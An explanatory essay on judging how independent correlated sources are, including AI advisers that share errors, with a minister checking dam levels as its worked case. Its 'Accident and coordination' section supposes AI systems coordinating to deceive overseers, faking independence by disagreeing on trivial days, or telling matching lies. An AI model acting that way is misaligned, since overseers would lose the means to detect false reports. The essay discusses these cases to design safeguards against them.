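Suppose the minister asks a second AI system to summarise the same database that her AI adviser used. When a dam is above its limit, the adviser wrongly reports it as normal 5% of the time. In 4% of cases the database contains a wrong figure, and in 1% the adviser misreads a correct one. The second system repeats all the wrong figures but rarely misreads the same correct figures as the adviser. If 40 dams are above their limits, the adviser misses two on average, and 1.6 of those are missed by the second system too. If the second source had been equally prone to error but had never used the database, both would have missed only 0.1 on average.

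Goldman describes two ways Y can pass the test. Y can reach its conclusion without relying on X, as when two people each see the same event. Y can also listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X overlooked, and agree only if those objections fail. The second system could do this if the minister gave it the adviser's reasons and the logged raw readings, and asked which figures a model had estimated.

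Barnett asks whether a person could have predicted with certainty, before consulting the second source, that it would agree. If so, the two opinions count as only one. Answering her question doesn't require knowing any probabilities. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about dependent sources isn't true in general. Ignoring everyone who relies on somebody else would indeed be a mistake, because a follower may have chosen her guru after checking his record, and her agreement then gives an outsider some evidence about him. But she is also more likely to agree with a guru who is right, so she passes the test above.

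### What ten similar sources are worth

Most sources are neither blind followers nor completely independent. Their correlation, ρ, measures how far their errors vary together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always rise and fall in step. Suppose *n* sources each estimate a water level, each with an error of variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of the error in their average is

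σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of *m* independent sources would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the *n* are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits Clemen and Winkler (1985) with working out how many independent experts a group of correlated experts is equivalent to. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. As the number of sources grows, the equivalent number approaches one divided by the correlation, so at 0.5 no number of sources is worth more than two independent ones. At 0.1, ten sources are worth 5.3 and the limit is ten. The minister therefore gains more by finding one source with different weaknesses than by adding twenty of the same kind.

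The formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate and that she gives them equal weight. It also leaves out any bias they share, such as one all the keepers get from the same assistant, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their mean.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard called Helm, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on one run by Hugging Face. On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models' wrong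 answers matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

These rates of agreement are not ρ, so they can't go into the formula, but several studies from 2026 measured correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges, made up of various models and prompts, to check product data for online shops. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 models estimate quantities that nobody can simply look up. The last column shows the formula's result for each study's average correlation.

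| Study | Sources | Correlation | Worth in independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.2, three forecasters provide as much evidence as 2.1 independent ones.

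The result also depends on the panel's task. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two votes when an answer was either right or wrong, and between 2.3 and 3.8 people when the task was to reproduce how human opinion divided.

In Kohli's test, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, so a disagreement is a good reason to send an engineer.

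Counting votes can waste that signal. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of that is luck, since 15 guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer. Discussion among the models doesn't help much either. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. The minister should collect each system's answer before it sees the others'.

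Exam questions may exaggerate the problem, because a tempting wrong option can attract every model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, also found that some of the pattern in 24 models' errors came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small model. But Fortuna and Bertalanič collected estimates without offering answer options, and the errors still had a correlation of 0.59. None of these studies tested summaries of dam readings, so the ministry can't simply adopt their figures.

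### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. They hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having several teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

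Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. At those failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, but forgot that this angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Some parts of the problem were probably hard, and people tend to make mistakes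 in the same places.

The experiment used one problem, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson conclude that extra versions may add less reliability than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. After analysing the faults further, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent shared failures.

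Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. The ministry could get ten versions of its signature checker in an afternoon. But if one model wrote them all, they might share even more faults than the students' programs did.

### Where common errors come from

AI systems with different names can have several things in common:

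- **Training data.** If two models learned from the same manual, and it gives the wrong height for a dam's crest, both may repeat that height.
- **A base model.** Two companies can adapt the same model and sell the results under different names. If the original took "wet patch" to mean rain, both products may do so too.
- **An owner.** One company may instruct all its products to avoid alarming language.
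- **An upstream feed.** Two unrelated models will make the same mistake if both receive last night's estimated readings from one database.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from Google and a company called Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public connection between the two. In Kohli's test, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditing model from another family shared no fewer errors with the model whose work it replaced. In *SynthAVE*, however, judges from different families were less correlated (0.34) than judges from the same family (0.53).

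The minister therefore has to measure how independent her sources are. Random visits give her engineers true levels to compare with both systems' reports. They can then take the cases where at least one system was wrong and calculate the share in which both gave the same wrong answer, a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). If the share is 80%, the second system will rarely expose the first one's errors, no matter who made it.

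### Instruments that work in different ways

Separate sources are easier to find if they measure something by different physical processes. Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) illustrates this with small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. The dots might have been part of the cell or an artefact of the instrument. Researchers fixed slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then applied a fluorescent stain, photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, and found the dots in the same places.

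One microscope passes electrons through the specimen, while the other records light that the specimen gives off. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated processes kept producing the same false pattern. His mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts but changed his mind within five minutes of examining the pictures. The argument applies only to faults in the instruments. Both microscopes were used on the same slices, so if the slicing had damaged the cells, both might have shown the damage.

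The minister can apply this to a reservoir. A pressure gauge measures the weight of the water above it, a radar satellite times a pulse's echo off the surface, and a person reads the staff by eye. Mud can block the gauge, steep banks can confuse the radar, and the person can mistake a 3 for an 8, but there is no reason to expect these faults to produce the same false level. Suppose a wrong reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within a ten-metre range. The chance that a second wrong reading lands within ten centimetres of the first is about 2%, and the chance that a second and a third both do is about 1 in 2,500.

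AI may be present in all three channels. A learned filter may smooth the gauge's signal, another model may pick the water's echo out of the radar data, and the keeper's phone may word his message. The three can still provide independent evidence if each model works from its own instrument's signal and that signal is strong enough to determine the answer. If the signal is weak, the model's estimate will shift towards the usual level for October. Two models trained on the same river will shift in the same direction, most of all in a storm, when signals are poor and the water is not at its usual level. Their errors may therefore be more correlated in a flood than in the dry months when the correlation was measured.

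Even physically different instruments can share errors. If technicians set the pressure gauge to match the measuring staff, a mistake in the staff's zero point will affect both. If the satellite company corrects its estimates using the ministry's gauges, its agreement with them adds little evidence. The minister should also get the satellite figure directly from the company and the staff reading by telephone, because a shared database could alter all three readings. Since the satellite may pass over a reservoir only every ten days or so, it may not help her tonight, but it can show her whether a gauge has been reliable.

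### Accident and coordination

Past errors can reveal a weakness that two systems share, but not a plan to deceive. Suppose the adviser and a contractor's model have erred on different days for ten years, so the correlation between their errors is close to zero. That record offers no protection if someone who controls both decides to hide one flood. A careful conspirator would even let the two systems disagree on days that don't matter, to make them look independent.

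Hacking could set such a case aside because, he remarks, anyone who doubted the metal grid would have to imagine a "malign Cartesian demon" arranging for every microscope to show the same false picture. But in the minister's case, an adviser with access to both the gauge network and the satellite company's servers could arrange that kind of deception.

Two systems might also tell the same lie without communicating. Police question suspects separately because people who make up a story tend to differ on the details. Two copies of one model may invent the same details because they respond to questions in much the same way, so keeping AI systems apart is a weaker safeguard than keeping human witnesses apart.

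Even for accidents, testing has limits if the ministry needs them to be very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separate programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. By the rule used for random visits, the ministry would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that two gauges at one dam fail together on fewer than one day in 10,000.

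The ministry therefore needs different arrangements for the two dangers:

| Arrangement | Against accidental common errors | Against deliberate coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Different physical instruments | Strong, if they have no common calibration or feed | Forces a deceiver to falsify each one, unless one database carries them all |
| Different training data and base models | Useful, if measured errors differ | Weak, because different models can still cooperate |
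| Owners with opposed interests | Weak, because rivals can use the same data | Useful, because one side gains by exposing the other |
| Answers sealed in advance | Stops one source from copying another's error | Stops last-minute copying, but not an earlier agreement |
| Unannounced visits by people | Reveals errors that all the systems make | Reveals a false level, if the visitors are honest |

To seal its answer, each source sends a hash of it before seeing any other source's answer, then reveals the answer. The source has to combine the answer with a long random number before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash all 1,001 possible levels from 0.0 to 100.0 metres and find the one that matches.

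A source's interests can strongly affect its conclusions. Goldman cites an analysis of studies on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An insurer that would have to pay for a flood has a reason to contradict a reassuring adviser. The insurer may also raise too many alarms, which is another reason to make it cite the logged readings.

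The amount of separation needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For most dams, she might accept the gauge's reading until another source contradicts it. For the 40 dams above large towns, she could obtain three physically different measurements and send someone whenever any of them indicates danger. If each measurement gives a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of the others, those 40 dams will produce about one false alarm a day. Using the same rule for all 4,000 dams would produce about 119 a day, far more than the 20 dams her ten teams can reach.
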